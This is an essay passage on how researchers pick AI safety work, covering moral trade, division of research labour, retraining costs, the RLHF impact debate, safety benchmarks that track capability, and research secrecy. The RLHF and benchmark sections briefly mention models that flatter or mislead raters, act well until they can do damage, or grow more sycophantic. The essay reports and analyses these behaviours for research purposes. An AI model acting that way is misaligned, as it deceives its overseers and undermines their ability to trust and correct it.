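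Suppose that in a year the researcher could produce 10 units of cheaper training, 4 of testing, or 6 of organising other people's research. If she values each additional unit at 0, 5 and 2, her totals are 0, 20 and 12, and she should test models. Someone with the same skills who values each unit of cheaper training at 3 gets a total of 30 and should join the company. These values reflect both how scarce each kind of work is and how much its results matter, so people who rank causes differently will still disagree.

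### A swap that helps both causes

Two people who disagree about which problem matters most can sometimes both get an outcome they consider better. In Melchin's main example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem, but she has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina has come to think AI is far more important, but she trained in economics and has campaigned for farm animals. Melchin gives no figures, so suppose that Allison could do 10 units of AI safety work or 4 of animal welfare work, and Bettina could do 5 units of AI safety work or 8 of animal welfare work.

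| What they do | AI safety work | Animal welfare work |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on the cause she ranks first | 5 | 4 |
| They swap | 10 | 8 |
| Both work on AI safety | 15 | 0 |
| Both work on animal welfare | 0 | 12 |

If the two women swap causes, twice as much work gets done on each. Allison leaves the work for animals to the other woman, and neither has to persuade the other about which cause matters more.

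The bottom two rows show why this is hard to arrange. Suppose Allison cares only about animal welfare and Bettina only about AI. If Bettina moves to animal welfare, Allison gets 12 units of animal work by staying there, but 8 by moving to AI. If Allison moves to AI, Bettina likewise gets 15 units of AI work by staying, but 10 by moving. If only one of them moves, she gets nothing for her own cause. So each does better by her own ranking if she stays, whatever the other does, and they end up with 5 units of AI work and 4 of animal work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose sensibly for themselves both do worse than if they had cooperated. Melchin suspects that effective altruists may be stuck in one, staying with their favourite causes because they expect everyone else to.

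The dilemma disappears if each cares enough about the other's cause. If Allison alone moves, the world gains 10 units of AI work and loses 4 of animal work. She should move even without a promise from Bettina if she thinks a unit of AI work is worth more than 0.4 units of animal work. For Bettina the threshold is 5 ÷ 8, so she should move if she thinks a unit of animal work is worth more than 0.625 units of AI work.

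One commenter on the post was doing something like this, working on biological risks because they suited the commenter's skills, despite thinking AI was the bigger danger. The commenter doubted that people would do the same when they saw a larger difference in value between two causes. Someone who thinks protecting the far future is hugely more valuable than helping animals now will hardly ever switch to animal work without a deal, and would also have the strongest reason to break one.

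The swap also depends on how good each is at her own cause. Suppose Allison could do 9 units of animal work instead of 4. She still has a comparative advantage in AI, because she gives up 0.9 units of animal work for each unit of AI work, while Bettina gives up 1.6. But if they swapped, Allison would lose, because Bettina would do only 8 units of animal work, fewer than Allison's 9. When each person takes one whole job, both can gain only if each is better than the other at the other's favourite cause. Both could still gain from the swap if Allison gave a fifth of her time to animals, which would produce 8 units of AI work and 9.8 of animal work in total. However, this arithmetic leaves out the effort Allison would need to keep up her expertise in two fields.

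### Trust, effort and moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord calls such arrangements moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to Paul's cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values a great deal.

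They need two kinds of trust. The first, which Ord calls factual trust, is that the other person will keep the bargain. They can check on each other and end the deal if someone cheats, which gives both a reason to carry on. They can also put money into an account and forfeit it if they break their promise. The second, counterfactual trust, is that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Paul, for example, might already have been about to give up meat. Contracts don't help with this, and Ord thinks it is easiest to manage between friends and over short periods, such as a year.

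Allison and Bettina would find factual trust fairly easy, because it is much easier to check where someone works than what she eats. Counterfactual trust would be harder. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and might have moved into AI safety anyway, and nobody can say with confidence what she would otherwise be doing in ten years. Her move is also hard to reverse, because she can't recover the time she spent retraining if Bettina returns to AI after three years.

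They also need to work about as hard as they would on the causes they prefer. If Allison is so bored by AI that her output falls from 10 units to 5, Bettina gains nothing from the swap. If Bettina's output falls from 8 to 4, Allison gains nothing. These figures leave room for a fairly large loss of enthusiasm, but they are generous. Melchin doubts motivation is the main obstacle, since many effective altruists have already changed causes at least once. But the commenter who worked on biological risks had struggled with motivation in an earlier public-health job, despite thinking the work valuable.

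Melchin accepts that two people will rarely be able to trade places, and suggests instead finding a donor who will give to the cause the person is leaving. Allison could also do this herself, without needing to find or trust Bettina, by taking a salaried safety job and donating part of her salary to animal charities.

Ord notes that ordinary charity jobs can work as moral trades too. A donor pays someone to do good work she wouldn't otherwise have done, which can be more efficient than doing it himself. Wages solve much of the trust problem, because either side can stop after any month. The donor with the malaria charity on his list couldn't test a model for dangerous behaviour, but he can pay someone who can, and she doesn't have to share his views about the future of humanity. Her views may still matter to the nonprofit, though, because she has to do the tests properly when nobody is checking.

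### How researchers divide themselves among problems

Most researchers never make such deals. They choose their own topics after looking at what others are doing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought this was the best possible arrangement. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces away to work on alone, hardly any will fit together. If they all work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever someone else adds a piece, and they finish the puzzle much faster. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could do. Polanyi thought scientists should pick problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them, since either would waste their abilities.

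He also thought it impossible to steer science toward public benefit, writing that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945 someone asked him and Bertrand Russell on a radio programme about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb provided an example within months.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to choose safe basic research fifty years in advance. It matters less for someone testing what a model can do this year. Polanyi explicitly excluded work in industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and companies do most of the work on the largest AI models. He also accepted that scientists might willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency.

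The more important limitation of Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is that it assumes all the helpers want to complete the same picture. He says scientists judge work by its plausibility, accuracy, importance to science, intrinsic interest and originality. Researchers who adjust to one another by these standards will fill the gaps that interest people in their field, but the standards give them no particular reason to prioritise gaps that are dangerous to leave open.

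Even people who share a goal can divide the work badly. The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrates this with a story about a very important molecule whose structure chemists want to find. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses them. In the story, only model-building could have revealed the structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

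Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives a formula for the chance that a method succeeds when *n* people use it:

**chance of success = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))**

Here *p* is the chance with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work. If there are *N* chemists and *k* is the same for both methods, the best number to put on the more promising one is

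***n* = (*kN* + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)) ÷ 2*k***

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and unlimited effort would give X-rays a 60% chance of success and model-building a 30% chance. The best division is then 57 chemists on X-rays and 43 on models.

| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
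| Everyone wants to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| They divide to give the group its best chance | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The hundredth chemist adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the group's chance of success by joining the 99 on X-rays. She would add nearly 1.5 points, about 70 times as much, by starting on models, even though everyone, including her, considers that method worse. A safety researcher choosing between a popular approach and a neglected one is in a similar position. She would do better to ask which approach would gain most from one more person, and that may not be the one she thinks most likely to work.

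She doesn't have to deceive herself to do this. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from working on it, and gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Their work was useful to geology, even if most geologists had good reasons at the time to think them wrong.

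The prize-seekers in the table do almost as well as the best possible division, because each person's chance of the prize falls as more people join the same method. Kitcher assumes that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win. With 72 people on X-rays and 28 on models, each has about a 0.8% chance of the prize, so nobody gains by switching. Selfish chemists may therefore serve the group better than unselfish ones who all follow the best evidence.

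This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose it takes 40 people to make full use of model-building, and the first few achieve very little. On Kitcher's formula, one chemist who switches alone gives the method a 0.06% chance of success, while ten who switch together give it 4.7%. Everyone might then stay with X-rays. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory head to switch and bring the junior researchers along. A researcher drawn to an area of AI safety where nobody works should find out whether one person can achieve anything there. If not, she might do more by recruiting colleagues first.

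Real science has something like Kitcher's prize in the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argues that the rule is especially good at spreading researchers among programmes when a second success adds little to the first, as with finding the structure of a molecule. But too many researchers can still end up in one programme, a problem Strevens examines in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

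Safety work often doesn't fit the favourable case. If a nonprofit finds that a model is safe to release, a second team that repeats the tests may do a great deal of good, particularly if it gets a different result. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages this kind of checking. Researchers who want credit will therefore tend to avoid it, so it is promising work for someone who cares more about the risk than about her reputation. Choosing it will probably hurt her chances if she later applies for academic jobs.

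### What it takes to change a researcher's topic

These theories mostly assume that people can change fields. Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining may get in the way, and the economist Kyle Myers estimated the size of that difficulty in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The NIH, which funds medical research in the US, invites scientists to apply for grants on narrow topics it wants to encourage, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each topic. Myers used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much funding would make up for changing direction.

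*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that a scientist would want to expect roughly $4 million before changing 30% of their work, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave a figure of an extra $1 million a year for a change of one standard deviation, a change it described as qualitatively small.

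Whether scientists applied for a grant depended far more on how close its subject was to their existing work than on the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the most similar 1% had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. To measure the grants' effects, Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and on subjects closer to what the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

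The $4 million is research funding for a laboratory, not a payment to the scientist, and the figure comes from biomedicine, where people train for many years and may own a lot of specialised equipment. A machine-learning researcher can keep most of her tools if she moves from cutting training costs to testing models, but very few if she moves to treaty negotiation. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. So his results are a reason to look first for safety work close to what a person already does, but they don't show that moving people wastes money.

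Researchers who change topics tend to produce less influential work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous topics. The penalty appeared across fields and at every career stage. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* reports that the study covered more than 25 million papers. The penalty applied even to researchers who switched to Covid-19 during the pandemic, although journals were extremely interested in the subject.

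Impact here mostly means citations, which may undervalue work that is useful to a small new field. In the earlier model, a newcomer half as productive as the average safety researcher still did far more good by joining than by just leaving capabilities work. The penalty is therefore more a reason to choose a nearby topic and allow time for learning than a reason not to switch.

### Retraining for AI safety in 2026

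Much of the current evidence on retraining comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers in AI safety and security. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the first stage lasts 12 weeks and includes housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. This costs far less than redirecting a biomedical laboratory, but it pays only for a trial period.

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded startups in the field. The 80% rate is high, but some of these alumni would have found such work anyway. If 50 of every 100 alumni would have, MATS moved only 30 into the field. The 50 is hypothetical, and the number might be higher for a programme that selects people already determined to work on safety.

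Of the 123 MATS alumni who replied to a 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with increasing their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together received more than twice as many mentions. Those three benefits help a person win a job that somebody else might have done nearly as well. The respondents chose whether to take part and were probably more successful than the average fellow, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how the programme helps.

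The MATS summer programme is hard to get into. It had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 people, with another 63 put on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). Yet *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. The programme now runs three times a year.

The field may have many promising beginners and too few people to supervise them. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. If the number of mentors limits its size, one more experienced researcher who agreed to supervise would open a place for somebody on the waiting list. If money or office space is the limit, a new mentor wouldn't help much. A beginner who turned down a place might easily be replaced, since the programme has plenty of other candidates. The waiting list is weaker evidence about posts for people with ten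 years' experience, who probably have fewer competitors.

A rejection is weaker evidence of poor fit than it feels. MATS found that its combined score was useful for ruling out the lowest-scoring applicants, but the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. An online coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them. These predictions may be weak partly because only successful applicants were rated, and they had already passed similar filters. Still, someone in the middle of the pool could easily be better than several of the people who got offers.

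Different areas of AI safety also require different skills. Mentors in interpretability, who study the inner workings of models, highly valued mathematics and research experience. Mentors working on how to oversee and control AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. A researcher who looks like a poor candidate for one area may therefore be a good candidate for the other.

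Lists of which roles are short of people go out of date quickly. In a 2018 post, Melchin thought effective altruist organisations lacked operations staff, who handle tasks such as hiring and finance, and people working on biological risks. A commenter recalled that the previous shortage had been of AI strategy researchers, and before that of web developers. In 1945, Polanyi helped the Royal Society compile a similar list, of neglected subjects in chemistry, but found it so vague and trivial that he told the committee's chairman he wouldn't support it at his own university.

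Another commenter described what can happen to people who follow such lists. Suppose C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is the more urgent need, so C takes that job and D does research. Then E arrives, who is better at operations than C. By now C would find it hard to return to research, where C's advantage over D was larger. The organisation had better operations in the meantime, which may or may not make up for losing C as a researcher.

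The current shortage is a reasonable guide when a job takes six months to learn, but someone considering a job that takes six years should ask who else is likely to enter the field. One commenter noted that universities produce about as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists, while effective altruists probably want five to ten times as many people working on AI as on biological risks. Biologists should therefore be easier to find as the movement grows, so someone equally suited to both fields might lean toward AI.

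### Objections to a separate safety profession

If a small group specialises in safety, everyone else may decide it is no longer their problem. Bengio, for example, was content for years to leave it to others. Suppose 50,000 capabilities workers each spend 2% of their time on safety, then stop because specialists now exist. The field loses the equivalent of 1,000 full-time people, about as many as worked in it in 2025. Their work would have been much less productive than that of specialists, because someone who spends 2% of her time on safety never gets past the basics. But some useful work needs only the basics, such as noticing an odd result and reporting it.

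One more specialist may not make other employees take less responsibility for safety. In a company with 100 safety staff, they probably already have an excuse to leave safety to specialists. A specialist can also make colleagues take more responsibility, by teaching them or giving them a test they can run themselves. The objection therefore applies more to how organisations use specialists than to whether a person should become one.

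A related objection is that safety works better when designers build it in from the start. Car designers, for example, include crumple zones, which fold in a crash and absorb some of the force. A tester can discover that a car protects its passengers badly, but only the designers can change the frame. Similarly, an outside tester of AI models can report a fault but may be unable to correct it, and a company in a hurry may release the model anyway.

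But designers have deadlines, so they may not look very hard for problems that would delay them. Crash tests improve cars partly because designers know that somebody will carry them out and publish the results. The objection is a good reason for some safety researchers to work close to the people who build models, and for testers to find out whether anyone will act on their reports, but it doesn't justify having no testers.

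The most important objection for an individual is that she may spend her career on work she does badly. This can harm the field as well as her. Suppose a newcomer takes up five hours a week of a senior researcher's time, and the senior researcher is four times as productive as the average. The field loses the equivalent of 20 hours of average work a week. If the newcomer works 40 hours a week, she has to be at least half as productive as the average researcher to make up for it. Most newcomers improve and need less help, so a bad first year isn't a serious problem, but if she is still doing badly in her fifth year, she should probably do something else.

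She also gives up whatever else she would have done. By the earlier calculation, joining safety work does far more than leaving capabilities work, but that calculation didn't include medicine, teaching or a well-paid job that would let her fund two testers. For someone whose talents are in fields far from AI, one of those may be the better choice even if she ranks AI as the most important cause.

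### Questions about one's own fit

A person considering safety work should first ask who else would do it, and compare herself with them. Melchin points out that people tend to compare themselves with their friends, who are usually similar to them. Someone whose friends all start organisations, but do it worse than she does, may conclude that she has nothing special to offer as a researcher. Another person may wrongly give up on starting an organisation because her friends are all better at it, even though hardly anyone outside her circle would try.

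The researcher with two offers then needs to know how many of her current skills she would still use. She could list the tasks in the tester's job and mark the ones she has already done. If she has done most of them, she might be useful within months. If she has done very few, she should ask whether another safety job would need less retraining, and whether the tester's work will still matter by the time she has learned it.

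A researcher choosing a specialty can also ask what would happen if the field grew to five times its size. Work that any bright graduate could learn would attract plenty of other people, but an unusual combination, such as experience running very large training jobs and an interest in testing them, would probably stay rare. If her advantage depends on a shortage that could end next year, she should prefer a job she can easily leave.

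A researcher considering safety work should ask whether she would do it well without much recognition. Repeating another team's tests, for example, may be valuable but lead to no prizes or promotions. She should also ask whether she could keep going if she came to think another cause was slightly more important, which is quite likely over a long career.

She can answer some of these questions only by trying the work. Twelve weeks is about 0.6% of a forty-year career, which is little time to spend for even a one-in-five chance of moving to much better work. Before she starts, she could write down what would count as a good result, such as finishing a small project that an experienced researcher finds useful, and what would make her stop. Choosing that standard fairly is much harder after three months of effort, when she has new friends in the field and would be embarrassed to leave.

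## Checking that a project helps safety more than it speeds up AI

Someone well suited to a safety project can still do harm by joining it if the project's spillover is large enough. In the earlier model, the break-even point was about 25 researcher-equivalents, but a researcher can't use that model to work out a particular project's spillover. She also can't infer it from the word "safety" in the job advertisement, because the employer chose how to describe the work.

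### Why the label settles so little

Some people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they could help people keep up with superintelligent AI. Others think they are obviously offensive because companies or governments could use them to influence or even dominate people. Both groups are well informed, and people in both often deny any ambiguity.

Many analysts thought the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s would make nuclear war more likely, even though it looks purely protective. A country that can stop its enemy's missiles has less reason to fear retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first. The analysts also thought the Soviet Union might do something rash in response to the shield.

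Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Nielsen finds it fairly easy to classify familiar safety measures such as flame-retardant building materials, but much harder to predict the long-run effects of a new technology, which depend on who ends up owning it and how their rivals react. An engineer can't learn either from the design. He recommends repeating the assessment regularly and getting independent opinions from people with different backgrounds.

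### Four categories and three projects

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define more precise terms in *Differential technology development* (2022). A risk-increasing technology does gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies the risky technology to reduce its harm, while a defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying it. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does.

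Suppose a team trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help making weapons. This training is a safety technology because it changes the chatbot itself.

Another team builds a program that finds and repairs security holes in hospital software. The program is defensive because it protects hospitals from attackers who use AI models that the team does not work on. But attackers could use the same program to find the holes. In that case, it reduces risk only if hospitals install the repairs before attackers can exploit the holes.

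A third team builds a narrow AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so that drug companies can use it instead of a general-purpose agent. The narrow system is a substitute only if the companies would otherwise have used the agent for that work, and it replaces nothing if they buy both.

These categories are useful because they require a researcher to name a danger and explain how her project would reduce it. They don't measure the size of the effect, and a project can belong to more than one. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests is also easier to sell, which gives its maker more money to build the next one. Safety researchers spent years arguing about a training method that had both effects.

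### The dispute over human feedback

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he was worried about advanced AI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they approved of. He expected this to eventually cause problems, since people can't always predict an action's consequences, and a model might behave well only until it had a chance to do serious damage. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even the simple version was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He hoped a working version would get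 people to study improvements, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

It worked better than he expected, and OpenAI later used it in products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing products ever. Critics then asked whether a safety project had helped start a race to build more powerful AI.

Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF before long, and that holding AI back by not developing it would mostly lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. He roughly guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models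 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, Christiano's main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, thought the damage was much greater. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Both then found an increase of 2 to 5% plausible. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was going to unusually dangerous research and that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other.

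They disagreed more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, Bing is evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were much worse for making a sellable product.

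These estimates are easier to judge in terms of lost safety research. If AI arrives a week sooner, a field of 1,100 people loses about 21 person-years of work. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would therefore mean a loss of about 20 to 85 person-years, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks a loss of about 170 to 340. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, it accounts for half of the loss. The loss would be larger if the field keeps growing, because the lost weeks are the last ones before powerful AI arrives.

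RLHF was worth developing if it advanced safety research more than it sped up AI. It may have, since researchers now study failures in models they couldn't have built without it, but nobody has measured the benefit. ChatGPT also brought people into safety work and changed the minds of others about AI risk, including Bengio. It brought people into capabilities work too, probably in larger numbers.

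Christiano conceded that the benefits came later than he had planned. He had expected more advanced methods, such as debate, to work on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

Habryka also noticed an inconsistency in how people defended the work. He remembered them saying that others would have developed RLHF anyway, but also that their own contribution had made a difference. If others would have developed a method anyway, most of the project's harm and benefit would have happened without it. The project's own effect is that the method arrives earlier, so anyone assessing a safety project should discount its harm and its benefit equally.

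This dispute is now mostly of historical interest because RLHF is a routine part of making a chatbot, often alongside ratings from other AI models and training on problems with checkable answers. One researcher's refusal to work on it would not affect whether companies use it. Safety researchers generally regard RLHF as useful but not sufficient, because people reward answers that look good to them, so a model can learn to flatter or mislead its raters. Christiano himself warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and thought each project should address a specific important failure.

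### Safety scores that rise with capability

A project's results can also be misleading. If a safety score goes up whenever a company builds a larger model, the company can report progress on safety without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety scores rise with model size.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks (standard tests) of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means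 the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy and confidence together | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
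| RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resistance to one kind of automated attack | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Not knowing things useful for making biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability or the computing power used in training.

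The result depends heavily on which of the two measures of confidence is used. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of such days. The Brier score improves with better calibration, but also with accuracy, so a more knowledgeable model gets a better score even if it is just as overconfident. RMS calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy.

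A high correlation suggests that larger models will reduce a problem anyway, so one more researcher adds less by working on it. It doesn't prove that research on the problem speeds up AI. A negative correlation suggests the opposite. Models became more sycophantic as they became more capable, so companies can't expect to fix sycophancy just by building larger ones. The negative result for weapons knowledge is less surprising, because models score as safer on that benchmark when they know less, and more capable models know more.

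These correlations come from comparing different models, but a safety researcher usually tries to improve one. She can measure spillover more directly by testing that model's safety and capability before and after applying her method. Ren and colleagues doubt that the field can rely on everyone to do this, because researchers have dropped such precautions before when building a better model was an easier way to raise a popular score.

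### What later studies added

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents choose dangerous actions when they have the tools to carry them out. Its safety scores correlated only about 10% with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This supports the view that some safety tests measure something other than capability. It also shows how easily researchers can give the same measure different labels. *PropensityBench* used LMArena ratings to measure capability, but a year earlier Ren and colleagues had treated them as a measure of alignment and found that they had a 62.1% correlation with capability.

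Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation with capability doesn't mean a benchmark measures safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data to compare benchmarks that seemed to be separate from capability. Most of these benchmarks had little correlation with one another, apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

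*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same aspect of safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because safety may have many parts that aren't closely correlated.

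Desai and colleagues also revised one of the more reassuring results from 2024, Ren and colleagues' finding that bias benchmarks were mostly separate from capability, with some exceptions. In the larger comparison, bias benchmarks were more closely related to capability than to one another. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of bias, was more closely related to reasoning than to other bias benchmarks. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A model may get these right because it is unbiased or just because it reads carefully. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

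Small samples can make these patterns look stronger than they are. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents and at first found, with seven models, a correlation of −64% between two safety benchmarks, as if models had to trade one kind of safety for the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction.

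They also found that a useless strategy could score well on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, because the measure gives no direct credit for recognising that a record is safe.

The main finding from 2024 has therefore held up, but avoiding benchmarks that track capability is not enough. A researcher also needs to know whether a score agrees with other tests of the same danger, and whether a model could score well without being any safer.

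### The cost of holding back

A researcher who takes spillover seriously may overreact and avoid useful work or keep it secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then studying the theory of alignment, tried secrecy as a general policy. Its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to the risks of openness it had seen.

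MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what intelligence and goals are, and it couldn't predict whether the results would help people build more powerful AI. If the results resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, MIRI should share them widely. But they might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though people can run an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI also found that its researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Otherwise they tended to avoid ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, which could include the best ones.

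It expected this to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, getting useful criticism and working with outsiders would be harder, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work was worth supporting.

Thomas Kwa, who had worked on a project with MIRI's Nate Soares, later thought his team had been too cautious. The team had worried that if it talked to other alignment researchers, a useful way of thinking might spread through them to OpenAI. In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa put the chance that this way of thinking was useful at 15%. Assuming it was useful, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people. The overall chance that something useful would spread was therefore about 2% in the first case and 8% in the second, and he concluded that the team should have shared more.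 Soares replied that he thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, but that this was very different from being confident that any particular idea would work. He also said he had left decisions about sharing to the team's leader.

Even a small chance of spillover can matter if the spillover would be large. Suppose secrecy makes a team of ten 20% less productive, so it loses two person-years of safety research a year. If publishing a year's work has a 5% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by two weeks, the expected loss is also about two person-years, because the whole safety field does about 42 person-years of work in two weeks. If publishing has the same 5% chance of bringing AI forward, but by a day at most, the expected loss is only about 0.15 person-years, and the team should publish.

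Two weeks is a large speedup for one team's ideas. It is within the range Christiano estimated for all of ChatGPT, a hugely successful product. So secrecy can make sense for an idea that might be as commercially important as RLHF, but it is hard to justify for most research. The case for secrecy is even weaker if a capabilities researcher would soon find the same idea.

The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that many alignment researchers now worry more about speeding up AI than about making it safe. Building an aligned general intelligence requires knowing how to build a general intelligence, so promising alignment work will usually have some bearing on capabilities. On this view, researchers who avoid any work that might advance capabilities will miss the alignment work most likely to succeed.

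This goes too far, because some safety work, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and most policy work, has very little effect on capabilities. One researcher who replied to the essay preferred to weigh each case separately, despite finding this stressful and never knowing whether the decisions were right. If AI developers were bound to discover an important idea anyway, this researcher would keep it private and return to it once somebody else had published it. That is reasonable if little safety research depends on the idea, but if a lot does, waiting could use up time that the safety field needs.

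A team can also share its work in a limited way, by showing it to a few critics outside the organisation or publishing its conclusions without the code. Asking other people before an irreversible release is a good precaution against the unilateralist's curse.

MIRI later turned towards policy and public outreach, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes, and *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* lists a book and its technical governance team's work among its recent results. This change doesn't show whether secrecy was a mistake, because the research might have failed anyway and outsiders can't assess what MIRI didn't publish. But MIRI wrote in 2018 that its worry about spillover mattered less if powerful AI was close, since new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. Anyone who now expects powerful AI within a few years has less reason to keep theoretical work secret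 than MIRI had then.

### Four questions about a project

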